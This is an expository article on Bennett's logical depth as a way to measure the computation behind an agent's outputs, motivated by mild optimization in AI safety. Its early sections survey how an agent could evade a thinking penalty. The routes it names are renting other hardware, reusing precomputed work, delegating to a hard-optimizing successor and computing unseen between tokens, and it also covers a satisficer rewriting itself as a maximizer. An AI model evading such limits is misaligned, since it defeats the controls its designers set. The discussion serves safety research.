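# Logical depth as a measure of the computation embodied in an agent's outputs

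## Why measure an agent's effort from its results?

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the computer programs that can produce them. One of its quantities, logical depth, measures how much computation an object shows evidence of. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends it as a way to say what increases when matter organizes itself, as when an aquarium of lifeless chemicals eventually becomes one with fish and green plants. Logical depth may also be useful in engineering. Some AI safety researchers want very capable systems to try less hard than they could, and one way to achieve this is to penalize a system for the computation it uses. That requires measuring the computation, and the obvious measures are easy to cheat. Logical depth is instead measured only from what the system has produced.

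### Charging an agent for thinking

The aim of trying less hard is called mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. An objective with this effect is surprisingly hard to write down. Suppose the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing to its score. The agent can never be certain it has succeeded, and a plan that works with probability 0.9999 still has a higher expected score than one that works with probability 0.999. More paint, more cars and more sensors will always raise the probability of success a little.

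Having the agent accept any plan above some threshold, which economists call satisficing, doesn't solve this problem either. The agent may still accept an extreme plan, since extreme plans also meet the threshold. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows. According to Arbital, a satisficer would also accept rewriting itself as a maximizer, provided the rewritten version meets the threshold.

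In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment (2022) proposes penalizing the search itself. An agent's thinking happens on a physical chip, so its objective can refer to that thinking, like anything else in the world, and include a penalty for it. Kinniment explains the effect with a slot machine that sells tickets, each bearing a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player may buy any number of tickets but cashes in only the best one. If tickets are free, the player should keep taking them until a perfect 1 turns up.

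Suppose each ticket costs c and the best ticket so far is worth x. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − x)/2. One more ticket therefore gains (1 − x)²/2 on average, and the player should stop once this is no more than c, which happens when x reaches 1 − √(2c). At a price of 0.02, the player should stop at 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. At 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average to ten tickets. At any price above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying. An agent choosing among candidate plans faces the same problem, with computation in place of money, so it takes the first plan that is good enough.

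This agent is still a maximizer. It settles for a good enough plan because its objective penalizes thinking, so searching further would lower its score. Unlike a satisficer, it is therefore not indifferent to becoming a more aggressive optimizer, and Kinniment tentatively suggests that its mildness might survive self-modification for this reason. However, a penalty on search only limits how many plans the agent considers. If the first plan to score above 0.8 is disastrous, the agent will carry it out as readily as any other. A general penalty on computation also applies to carrying out plans, so it biases the agent towards plans that take little computation to run, whether or not anyone wanted those.

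### How the meter goes wrong

Taylor and colleagues observed that nobody could yet penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because nobody knew how to measure optimization. Counting the agent's processor steps is the obvious substitute, and it works in a confined setting. Kinniment points to Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, a method that trains a neural network with a loss that includes a penalty for additional computation. Unlike that network, an agent that acts in the world can rent another computer, and a count of its own processor steps would miss the computation done there.

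The number of steps an agent takes depends on what its hardware can do in one step. One chip multiplies two numbers in a step while another multiplies two whole matrices, so an agent penalized for each step will favor the matrix chip whether or not it thinks any less. The agent can also use work that somebody did before the count began. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the work behind achievements, mentions a neural network trained on the values that a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. The network plays strongly without searching at all, because the engine had already done the search.

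In Sunehag's framework, any count of work depends on where the system boundary is drawn and which operations are counted. A language model often runs inside a controller program that writes its prompts, checks its answers and reruns the model when they fail. The count includes the controller's work only if the boundary encloses the controller as well as the model. Otherwise, the prompts are treated as inputs that took no work to produce.

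Delegation is the most blatant way for an agent to get around a limit on its effort. Arbital points out that a sufficiently clever but lazy person would eventually build an AI to do the job, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort, and that building a second, hard-optimizing machine should not count as mild just because it was easy. A rule against this is awkward to write because, as Kinniment notes, it would have to hold the agent responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors, but not for all the thinking that humans will do in the future. An agent may also do work that the measure misses. Tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time, are a popular proxy for its effort, but a token count would miss any extra computing the model does internally between tokens.

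Kinniment accepts most of this but argues that a poor penalty may still keep the agent from evading it. At first the penalty still discourages computation, so the agent takes the first decent plan it finds. If many decent plans don't involve evading the penalty, the agent will probably find one of them before it finds a way to evade it. But this protection weakens over time, because an agent that escapes the penalty once goes back to maximizing. If each step carries a 1% chance of escape, the chance of having escaped is 63% after 100 steps and above 99% after 500.

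Penalizing elapsed time instead would reward an agent for acquiring hardware, which is one of the things mild optimization was supposed to discourage. Elapsed time accrues no matter who does the computation, but a thousand machines in parallel can finish in a minute what would take one machine most of a day.

### Three amounts of work

All of these dodges change the process but can leave the result unchanged. The alternative is therefore to ignore the process and measure how much computation the result reflects. The same plan would then get the same measurement whether the agent found it using its own chip, a rented one, or a subordinate.

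"How much computation it reflects" could mean the work actually done, the least work that would have sufficed, or the work for which the result is evidence. These can differ greatly, as an example of Sunehag's shows. A checking program accepts exactly one string of 20 bits, and a search procedure tries the candidates in order until it finds that string. If the string is twenty ones, which comes last in the order, the work done is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tests. The least work needed depends on how many of the string's opening bits the procedure is given. Each one halves the search, so ten bits leave 1,024 tests and twenty leave one. Someone who sees twenty ones in a row and doesn't know about the checking program has no evidence that any work took place.

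A result can also be evidence of more work than was done by whoever delivers it. A chess endgame table lists, for every legal position with a handful of pieces, whether best play wins, loses or draws. The rules of chess fix every entry, but working the entries out takes a great deal of computing. A person who copies the table onto a disk does almost none of that work, yet the table is still evidence that a long calculation happened somewhere. An object's age is also a poor guide to the computation behind it. Bennett observes that an old rock may contain isotopes that date it accurately, although a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. He adds that intrinsic evidence supports claims about an object's origin only at some level of statistical confidence, because there are many ways to compute any given output. The designer of a thinking penalty wants to penalize the work an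 agent actually did, but can at best infer that work from the results.

Least work, which looks the easiest of the three to define, is informative only if there is a limit on how much information the agent may start with. Without a limit, the agent could be given the finished answer and would only have to copy it out. Setting a limit requires a way to measure the information in a single object.

### Kolmogorov complexity

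The theory deals in strings of bits. A text, a piece of software or a chess position converts into one directly, and so does a genome. A physical thing such as a bridge does so once somebody has decided how finely to describe it. Next, fix a universal computer, meaning one that can simulate any other when it has a suitable program, and stick to it. This is the reference machine, U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x and halt:

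K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

If x is the million-bit string 010101…, a program can produce it by writing "01" 500,000 times. That program needs 19 bits for the number and a modest fixed amount for the instructions, so K(x) is far smaller than a million. A string with no visible pattern can also have a short program. The first ten billion digits of π look patternless, and any code that treats them as random digits needs more than 33 billion bits. Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that a sender could instead transmit a formula for π and let the receiver's computer calculate the digits.

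The print program, at the other extreme, contains its output verbatim and copies it out. Every string has one, so a string's complexity is never much greater than its length. It can be slightly greater because a program for U must mark its own end, as no blank space follows it. The print program for a million-bit string must include the number of bits to copy, which takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to separate that number from the rest.

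The choice of universal computer U affects program lengths only up to a constant. Suppose that another machine, V, produces x from a 300-bit program, and that an interpreter for V, written for U, takes 2,000 bits. U can then produce x from 2,300 bits, the interpreter followed by the program. The interpreter adds the same 2,000 bits for every string, and an interpreter in the opposite direction also adds a fixed length, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant that does not depend on x. This result, the invariance theorem, applies to program lengths and not running times. It assumes that U runs an interpreted program at its original length, as sensible machines do (Bédard mentions an exception that requires its programs in unary). For a string of a million random bits, 2,000 bits is only 0.2% of the length, but for a string of 100 bits it far exceeds the complexity being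 measured. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, with serious effects on short strings.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, which can be proved by counting. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 programs of fewer than 8 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So at least 769 of the strings, just over three quarters, can't be compressed by more than 2 bits. In general, fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be compressed by more than c bits, so fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20. A string that can't be compressed much is called incompressible, and a long run of coin tosses will almost certainly produce one.

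K therefore does not measure effort. A string of a million coin tosses has close to the maximum complexity for its length, but Sunehag notes that a program storing it verbatim is close to the shortest possible and can print it without any search. The endgame table has low complexity because the rules of chess and a short instruction determine it, but computing it from them takes vastly longer than printing the coin tosses. Bennett accordingly treats algorithmic information as a measure of randomness.

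### Algorithmic probability

To treat a result as evidence one also needs to know how plausible its various possible origins are. Here the theory uses a monkey at a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1, which types a program into the reference machine at random. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the machine then outputs x and halts:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x

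The monkey types any particular program of 10 bits with probability 1 in 1,024. If a string had just three programs, one of 10 bits and two of 12, its algorithmic probability would be 1/1,024 + 2/4,096, or 3/2,048. That is about 2^(−9.4), close to what the shortest program contributes alone. In general, the negative logarithm of P(x) equals K(x) to within a constant. Because programs must mark their own end, the probabilities of all strings add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the monkey types something that never halts. Without that requirement, one could pad a program with any amount of junk, count each padded version as a new program, and drive the sum to infinity.

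We can now calculate how plausible it is that a string came from its print program. Suppose a 60-bit loop writes a string of 1,000 zeros, while the print program takes 1,020 bits. The monkey is 2⁹⁶⁰ times more likely to type the loop than the print program, so almost none of the string's probability comes from verbatim copying, and copying is a very implausible origin for it. For a string of 1,000 coin tosses, there is typically no program much shorter than the print program. Copying is a credible origin for that string because the print program supplies a substantial share of its small probability.

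## What is logical depth?

Copying is a plausible origin for a string of coin tosses but a very implausible one for a run of zeros. Logical depth considers running time as well as plausibility. A string is deep if all its plausible origins are slow, and shallow if any of them is fast. Deciding how plausible an origin must be to count is hard, and Bennett considered three definitions before settling on a fourth.

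### The work a message saves

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin first published the idea in 1977 and credited an unpublished manuscript of Bennett's, according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023). Bennett's own account, *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, followed in 1988. It starts from the value of a message, in a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) reproduces.

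Bennett's example is an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets on every day for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, since a program can calculate it from them, but it saves its owner a great deal of calculation. A list of coin tosses contains far more information but saves its owner none. Obvious repetition has no value either, because the receiver could have filled it in at once. Bennett attributes the ephemeris's value to what he calls buried redundancy, the parts that a receiver could have worked out unaided, but only with a lot of work. He equates the value of a message with "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator".

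The definition says "plausibly" because the sender may have copied the table from somebody else. Depth also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the answer. An ephemeris for an imaginary solar system would be just as deep as the real one if it were equally hard to calculate, but it would be useless to a navigator.

### The shortest program as the likeliest history

Bennett treats the programs that output x as rival explanations of x, much as a physicist treats theories that predict the same observations. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he justifies the analogy on the grounds that universal computers can carry out any formal deduction and, presumably, simulate any physical process. Occam's razor then favors the shortest program. The size of this preference can be calculated, because a monkey typing at random is 2ˢ times less likely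 to type a given program than one that is s bits shorter. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x.

This is an assumption about how the world produces things, and no theorem guarantees it. An old ephemeris might record a century of nightly observations, made without equations. In that case, the shortest program simulates the planets' motion, and its running time is the time needed for that simulation. Depth therefore doesn't distinguish a calculation somebody performed from a physical process that would take as long to calculate.

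The razor also applies to programs, since a program is itself a string. A program compressible by s bits contains s bits of what Bennett calls ad hoc assumptions, details that a more economical hypothesis would have explained. The shortest program for a string has almost none. Suppose the shortest program for x had 5,000 bits, and some 4,000-bit program printed those 5,000 bits. Adding a brief instruction to run the 4,000-bit program and then run its output would produce x from little more than 4,000 bits, so the 5,000-bit program would not be the shortest.

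### Bennett's definitions

The simplest definition of a string's depth is the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. This definition is unstable when a much faster program is only slightly longer. Suppose the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string has 1,017 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while its print program has 1,020 bits and runs for about a thousand. The string's depth is then a trillion. On another machine, whose print instruction is four bits shorter, the print program is the shortest and the depth is about a thousand. Small changes to the string can have the same effect. Short summaries of the subject still use this definition. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) uses it in the introduction but adopts a more robust one for its theorems.

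Bennett solved this by also considering programs slightly longer than the shortest. A string's depth at significance level s is the least running time among all programs for it that are at most s bits longer than the shortest. The string above has a depth of a trillion at s = 2 but only a thousand at s = 3, so the larger figure is weak evidence. Changing the machine still changes the lengths of programs, but only by a limited number of bits, so a claim of depth still holds if s is comfortably larger than that number.

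Encyclopedias usually define logical depth by this near-shortest version, and research papers often do too. For example, *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) attributes it to Bennett, and *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) opens with it. Bennett himself rejected it because it treats programs one at a time. Suppose the shortest program for x has 5,000 bits and is very slow, and every fast program has at least 6,000 bits. At s = 500, the near-shortest version makes x deep. But there might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fast programs of 6,000 bits. The monkey types each of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, so its total chance of typing one of these fast programs is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the same as its chance of typing the slow one. A fast origin is then as likely as the slow one, so x should not count as deep.

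Algorithmic probability takes care of this by adding the programs up. Let P_t(x) be the part of x's algorithmic probability that comes from programs finishing within t steps:

P_t(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x within t steps

As t increases, P_t(x) climbs towards the full value P(x). The depth of x at significance level s is the time at which it comes within a factor of 2⁻ˢ:

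depth of x at level s = min { t : P_t(x) ≥ 2⁻ˢ P(x) }

Bennett reads this as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that x arose in fewer than t steps. If x is deeper than t at level s, the hypothesis is less likely than s tails in a row from a fair coin, which is about one chance in a thousand for s = 10 and one in a million for s = 20. These odds depend on the assumption that randomly typed programs fairly represent the ways x could have come about.

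Bennett's final definition returns to single programs but judges them differently:

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }

Here T(p) is the running time of p on the reference machine. The depth of x is the least time in which the machine can produce x from a program that is compressible by fewer than s bits. Readers easily confuse this with the near-shortest version, which compares the length of p with K(x), the length of the shortest program for x. The final definition instead compares it with K(p), the length of the shortest program that prints p. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that the intuition differs as well. In the near-shortest version, a string is deep if all its fast programs are much longer than its shortest one, whereas the final definition requires all its fast programs to be compressible.

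Whether a fast program is compressible depends partly on how many other fast programs produce the same output. In the earlier example, the shortest program for the string x has 5,000 bits. If only one 6,000-bit program produces x quickly, that program can be described indirectly, with instructions to compute x by the slow method and then try 6,000-bit programs, each for a limited time, until one of them outputs x. This description takes about 5,000 bits, plus a modest number for the search instructions and the time limit. The fast program is compressible by nearly 1,000 bits, so the definition excludes it at s = 500. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fast programs, a description must also identify which one to select, which takes up to 1,000 more bits. For most of them, this cancels the saving, so x is shallow.

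Any program p for x that passes the near-shortest test also passes the final one, at almost the same significance level. The machine can produce x by expanding a description of p and running the result, so K(x) exceeds K(p) by at most a constant. A program within s bits of K(x) is therefore compressible by at most s bits plus that constant. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fast programs show that the converse is false. Apart from the small shift in s, a string is never deeper under the final definition than under the near-shortest one, and it is sometimes much shallower.

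### How the probability version and the final version are related

Bennett chose the final definition over the probability version because it seemed to give a stronger form of his slow growth law, the theorem that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. The two definitions otherwise hardly differ. Lemma 3 of the 1988 paper shows that converting between them leaves the time unchanged and shifts the significance level by at most about K(s), the number of bits needed to state s. For s = 1,000, that means ten bits for the number itself, a few more to mark its end, and the usual constant.

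Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) give a short proof in two directions in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*. For the first direction, suppose that every program producing x within t steps can be compressed by s bits. We can replace each one with its compressed form and an instruction to expand it and run the result. The replacements also output x, though perhaps slowly, and each is about 2ˢ times as likely as the program it replaces. Their total probability cannot exceed P(x), so the fast programs contribute at most a fraction of about 2⁻ˢ of P(x). This makes x deep under the probability version too.

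For the other direction, suppose that the fast programs supply less than 2⁻ˢ of P(x). If we multiply the probability of each one by 2ˢ, their total is still below P(x), and the total over all strings is still below 1. By a standard result of coding theory, if a computer can generate a list of probabilities that sum to at most 1, there is a code that gives an item of probability 2⁻ᵐ a codeword of about m bits. This code gives every fast program a codeword about s bits shorter than the program itself, so every fast program is compressible. The decoder also needs to know s, which takes about K(s) bits to specify.

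### Relative depth

An ephemeris is deep for someone who starts from nothing, but not for someone who already has another copy. Relative depth allows for this by supplying a string w free of charge:

D_s(x | w) = min { T(p, w) : U(p, w) = x and |p| − K(p | w) < s }

T(p, w) is the running time of p when the machine can also read w, and K(p | w) is the length of the shortest program that prints p when it can also read w. The ephemeris is shallow relative to another copy or to a table of the same positions in different coordinates, but it remains about as deep as before relative to the equations of motion, because the equations take few bits to state and save almost none of the calculation.

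Both parts of the definition need access to w, as one of Bennett's examples shows. Let x be a deep string and r a string of coin tosses of the same length. Copying r and flipping its bit wherever x has a 1 gives a third string, y. On its own, y is as random as r, and both are almost certainly shallow. Anyone who has both can recover x in a single pass by noting where they differ. The print program for y is fast, and without r it is incompressible. With r available, it can be described much more briefly by computing x with its short, slow program and flipping the corresponding bits of r. The print program therefore no longer counts as economical, and y is deep relative to r.

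Sunehag similarly extends the near-shortest version. His measure also lets the system under study start with its own stored information, and it lets a task accept several different outputs. For an agent, the natural choice of w is the state of the world before the agent acted, so that the agent doesn't get credit for an ephemeris that already existed.

### Four strings

Four strings, each a million bits long, illustrate how the definition classifies strings. The figures below are rough and assume a machine that reads or writes about one bit per step, so no string of this length can have a depth much below a million.

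| String | Shortest known program | Its running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 bits | about a million steps | about a million |
| Coin tosses | about a million bits | about a million steps | about a million |
| Binary digits of π from the trillionth on | under 1,000 bits | over a trillion steps | over a trillion, if there is no shortcut |
| Diagonal string for a trillion steps | under 1,000 bits | about 2 to the power of a trillion | over a trillion, proved |

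The zeros and the coin tosses are at opposite extremes of Kolmogorov complexity, but both are shallow. The loop that writes the zeros and the program that prints the coin tosses are equally fast, and neither program can be compressed much, so both count as economical.

With the digits of π, the print program is just as fast, but it can be compressed by about 999,000 bits because a short program can calculate the digits it contains. It therefore doesn't count at any significance level below that. The known short programs take more steps to reach later digits, and more than a trillion to reach the trillionth. Whether the digits are deep depends on whether a short program could reach them much faster. Bennett, who uses the second million digits as his example, says only that such a string may be deep, since nobody had proved that no fast, short program exists.

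Bennett constructs a string that is certain to be deep by choosing one that fast programs are unlikely to produce. His procedure fixes a length n and a time limit T, here a million bits and a trillion steps. It runs every possible program for T steps and records P_T(x) for each n-bit string x. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and there are 2ⁿ such strings, so at least one has P_T(x) below 2⁻ⁿ. The procedure outputs the alphabetically first string below that threshold.

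Fast programs give this string a probability below 2^(−1,000,000). The procedure just described is also a program for the string. It needs fewer than 1,000 bits, mostly for the instructions, because the numbers a million and a trillion have short descriptions. The string's full probability P(x) is therefore at least 2^(−1,000). Fast programs contribute less than one part in 2^(999,000) of that probability, so the string is more than a trillion steps deep at a significance level of 999,000 bits.

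The construction works only for some choices of n and T. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives the significance level as n − K(T) − O(log n), where the small last term accounts for stating n. If T has no pattern, stating it may take as many bits as the string has, which leaves no significance. T must also be larger than n. Otherwise no program has time to write n bits, every string passes the test, and the procedure outputs the first one alphabetically, a run of zeros.

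The procedure is also very slow. To guarantee a depth of a trillion steps, it runs for about 2 to the power of a trillion steps. Bennett's 2012 essay argues that physical processes can produce deep objects much faster, in time polynomial in their depth, provided that cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist. These are short, fast programs whose output no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses.

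### Depth as a curve

Because depth depends on the significance level s, each string has a curve of depths, with s on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. The curve never rises, because a larger s admits more programs. It starts near the running time of the shortest program and ends near that of the print program.

For a long list of search puzzles, depth falls gradually as the significance level s rises. Take a short checking program, like the one in Sunehag's example, that accepts exactly one 40-bit answer to each of 25,000 numbered puzzles, and suppose that nothing beats trying the candidates in turn. Together, the answers form a string of a million bits. A program that contains only the checker and the search instructions is short, but it needs up to 2⁴⁰ tests for each puzzle, or about 27 quadrillion in all. A program that also contains the first 20 bits of every answer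 is 500,000 bits longer and needs at most 2²⁰ tests for each puzzle, or about 26 billion in all. A program that contains every answer in full needs no search. The string is therefore quadrillions of tests deep when s is low, billions deep at around s = 500,000, and shallow once s nears a million. For the digits of π, if there is no shortcut to computing them, the depth curve stays level for most of its length and then drops sharply. Storing half of the digits in the program saves no time, since the other half still takes a trillion steps to reach.

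A string's length thus limits how significant its depth can be, but not how deep it can be. Semenov and colleagues recall an example that the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. This description of the factor is very short, but computing the factor from it was very hard at the time. The factor has at most 137 bits, and on most machines the instructions for factoring alone would take more than that. The shortest program that produces the factor therefore just stores it, so the factor is shallow even though finding it once took a lot of work.

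A single extra bit of significance can make the curve drop sharply. Antunes and colleagues consider the largest such drop in depth for any n-bit string, which grows with n faster than any computable function. The shortest programs for some n-bit strings run longer than any computable bound in n, since otherwise one could compute Kolmogorov complexity by waiting long enough. Print programs finish in a time that is easy to calculate. Only about n one-bit increases in s separate the two, so at least one of them must account for a large share of the fall. A single figure for depth can therefore mislead badly if it is quoted without its significance level and some idea of the curve nearby.

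In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov had proposed studying nearly the same curve with its axes exchanged, which shows how the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps changes as t increases. According to Semenov and colleagues, he never published the study. One possible reason is that running times depend on the machine. Later authors avoided this problem by measuring time on a very coarse scale set by the busy beaver function B(n), the largest number that a halting program of at most n bits can output. B(n) outgrows every computable function, so changing the machine, or even slowing it exponentially, moves a point on this scale only slightly. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) plots the curve in this form, descending from the length of the print program to K(x).

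Vereshchagin and Shen find that, on that scale, all of Bennett's definitions except the first produce the same curve. The choice between them matters only for running times that a real computer might achieve. Bennett was interested in those times. One of his examples of depth was the digits of π, which a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

### Omega and the halting sequence

Chaitin's Omega, written Ω, is the chance that the monkey types a program that eventually halts. It is the sum of P(x) over all outputs x. Its first thousand binary digits are enough to determine which of the more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate programs of 1,000 bits or fewer halt. Someone who knows those digits can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total eventually reaches the number that the digits represent. After that, no further program of 1,000 bits or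 fewer can halt, because it would push the total above Ω.

The halting sequence records the same answers at full length, with a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. Bennett proved that this sequence is deep in a strong sense, which Bienvenu and Porter state precisely. For any computable time limit, the shortest program that produces an opening stretch of the sequence within the limit is longer than the shortest program that produces it with no limit, and the difference grows without bound as the stretch gets longer. The sequence is highly redundant, since about a thousand bits determine its first 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but exposing that redundancy takes longer than any computable limit allows.

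Ω contains the same information but is shallow, because its digits have no redundancy left to expose. Suppose a program much shorter than 1,000 bits could output the first thousand digits of Ω. A slightly longer program could then use those digits to collect the outputs of all halting programs of up to 1,000 bits, and print a string that is not among them. This program would itself be under 1,000 bits, but no program that short can output the string, which is a contradiction. The digits of Ω are therefore incompressible, like coin tosses, and a program that simply prints them is about as short as any that outputs them.

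Bennett's 2012 essay calls an object ambitious if it sets off a long but finite computation when a universal computer receives it as input. Such an object may determine a vast amount of computation without being evidence that anyone has carried it out. For example, the opening digits of Ω, together with instructions for using them, are ambitious. The computation they set off produces the corresponding part of the halting sequence, and only that output is deep.

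## What does a deep result prove about the work behind it?

A deep object is evidence of past work because a fast process that starts from something shallow has only a small probability of producing one. Bennett proved this result, the slow growth law, in the 1988 paper that set out his definitions.

### The slow growth law

Take any string x, and let the monkey type a program q that can read x. The program runs for T(q, x) steps and outputs a string y. Choose a significance level s₁ for the input and a larger one, s₂, for the output. Then

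Pr[ D_s₂(y) > D_s₁(x) + T(q, x) + c ] < C · 2^(−(s₂ − s₁))

where c and C are constants that depend only on the reference machine. In words, the output is almost never deeper than the input by more than the time it took to transform one into the other.

The law needs two significance levels because a random program can be lucky. A monkey typing at random has about one chance in a thousand of typing any particular ten bits, so ten bits of apparent evidence in the output may be only luck. The gap between s₁ and s₂ allows for this. If the two levels were equal, the bound would be C, which is useless.

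The proof starts with p, the fastest program for the input x that is compressible by fewer than s₁ bits. The running time of p is the depth of x at level s₁. Suppose p has 50,000 bits, s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 11,000. Since p is compressible by fewer than 1,000 bits, every program that prints p has more than 49,000 bits, so the chance that the monkey types one is at most about 2^(−49,000).

A short, fixed header can join p to the random program q by making the machine run p, keep the output x, and run q on it. The machine can detect where p stops and q starts because programs mark their own ends. The joined program outputs y, and its running time is the sum of the running times of p and q, plus a constant for the header.

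If y is deeper than that at level s₂, the joined program produces y in less time than the depth of y. The joined program therefore can't be one of the economical programs for y, so it must be compressible by at least 11,000 bits. We call q a bad program if this happens.

The last step is to bound the chance that the monkey types a bad program. A joined program is about 50,000 bits longer than q. If q is bad, the monkey's chance of producing the joined program as output is about 2^(11,000) times the chance of typing it directly, or about 2^(−39,000) times the chance of typing q. Summed over all bad programs, this comes to about 2^(−39,000) times the chance that the monkey types a bad one. Anyone who has a joined program can recover p by cutting off the header and everything after p, so the sum can exceed the chance of producing p, about 2^(−49,000), by at most a constant factor. The chance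 of typing a bad program is therefore at most about 2^(−49,000) / 2^(−39,000) = 2^(−10,000), which is 2^(−(s₂ − s₁)).

The constant C covers the header and the instructions for cutting. Bennett estimates that the simple algorithms implicit in the proof typically take a few thousand bits. If they take 3,000 here, the bound becomes 2^(−7,000), which is still negligible. But with a gap of only 30 bits, the law would establish nothing. The time bound is also approximate on most machines. One universal computer may need t² steps to do what another does in t, so the law holds only to within a polynomial in the running time.

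For infinite sequences, Bienvenu and Porter give a shorter proof that needs no significance levels. They compare a string's algorithmic probability with its probability under a computable distribution, which takes the place of the fast programs. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable distribution, the ratio of the first probability to the second grows without bound over longer and longer initial segments. A transformation with a computable time limit turns a computable distribution on its inputs into a computable distribution on its outputs. Bienvenu and Porter show that the ratio for an output is then at most a constant times the ratio for the input, so if the output is deep, the input must have been deep too. They also prove that an algorithm supplied with coin tosses has probability zero of computing a strongly deep sequence, even with no time limit.

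Bennett considers a law of this kind essential to any measure of organization, and he rejects some rival measures because they violate it. One is the amount of information that distant parts of an object share. He points out that smashing glass with a hammer creates a great deal of this shared information almost instantly, because the fracture surfaces of the fragments match.

### Where the process started

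The slow growth law allows a fast process to produce a deep output if the input was already deep. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria, which are much deeper than the nutrient was. Nearly all of that depth came from the first bacterium. Without that bacterium, the second law of thermodynamics would still allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria, but the slow growth law makes this extremely improbable.

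The starting depth has to be that of everything the process could use, taken together. In the earlier example, the string of coin tosses r and its altered copy y are each almost certainly shallow, but together they reveal the deep string x. Bennett notes that putting two such strings side by side immediately makes a deep object. An agent with access to two shallow files may therefore start from something deep.

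The transforming program can also contain deep information itself. The monkey has a 2^(−n) chance of typing any particular n-bit program, so a short program is too probable to be one of the rare exceptions. In the example above, no program of 7,000 bits or fewer can be an exception. A program of a million bits, however, might contain an entire ephemeris and print it immediately. The monkey would almost never type that program, but agents aren't built by random typing. Applying the law to an agent therefore requires counting its code and memory as part of x, including any deep information already stored there. The random program q then represents only the short instructions and chance events that come afterwards.

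### A lower bound on past work

Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound on the work between two states of the world:

T(q, x) ≥ D_s₂(y) − D_s₁(x) − c, except with the small probability above

If the world was a billion steps deep before an agent acted and the agent's output is a trillion steps deep, producing that output from that world almost certainly took at least 999 billion steps. If the world was already two trillion steps deep, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

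Bennett also uses the law in reverse, to limit depth when the process is known. If a computer can simulate a physical system in t steps, the system is unlikely to have produced anything much deeper than t. Neither use gives an upper bound on T, which is needed to check that an agent stayed within an effort limit. Suppose the limit is 100 billion steps. An output a trillion steps deep, produced from a starting point a billion steps deep, shows that somebody exceeded the limit. But a shallow output could have come from any amount of work beyond the little needed to write it out.

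Even the lower bound supports a claim about the past only with other assumptions. The law limits how often fast processes produce deep outputs from shallow inputs. To conclude that a particular deep output had a slow origin, we must also compare that origin with other explanations. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers whether a seemingly deep structure might be a rare thermal fluctuation. A Boltzmann brain, for instance, is a fluctuation just large enough to produce a human brain that works for a moment and remembers a past that never happened. Over a long enough time in a universe at equilibrium, such fluctuations would be common, and deep objects would no longer be good evidence of a long history. Bennett concludes that the inhabitants of any universe that will eventually reach equilibrium must simply assume that they live early in its history.

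Copying is a much more realistic alternative for an agent's output. A copied result is still evidence of work, but the work was done earlier, perhaps by someone else. In *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz describe depth as computational work added to an object's information and stored in its organization. They prove that an infinite sequence must be strongly deep if it can be used to compute more than a negligible share of all computable sequences within some fixed computable time limit. A sequence of coin tosses fails this condition, even though it contains far more information than the halting sequence. The theorem supports Bennett's view that an ephemeris is valuable because somebody has already done the calculations.

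The stored work may be very old. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as a product of long evolution, and even a microscopic one can be evidence of that history. Bennett found a pull-tab from a beer can on the ground outside a conference hotel and argued that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Asked to compare the tab with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he replied that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". Building the palace took far more work than stamping out a pull-tab, but both are evidence of the same biological and cultural evolution. Measuring the builders' contribution would require the palace's depth relative to the world they started from.

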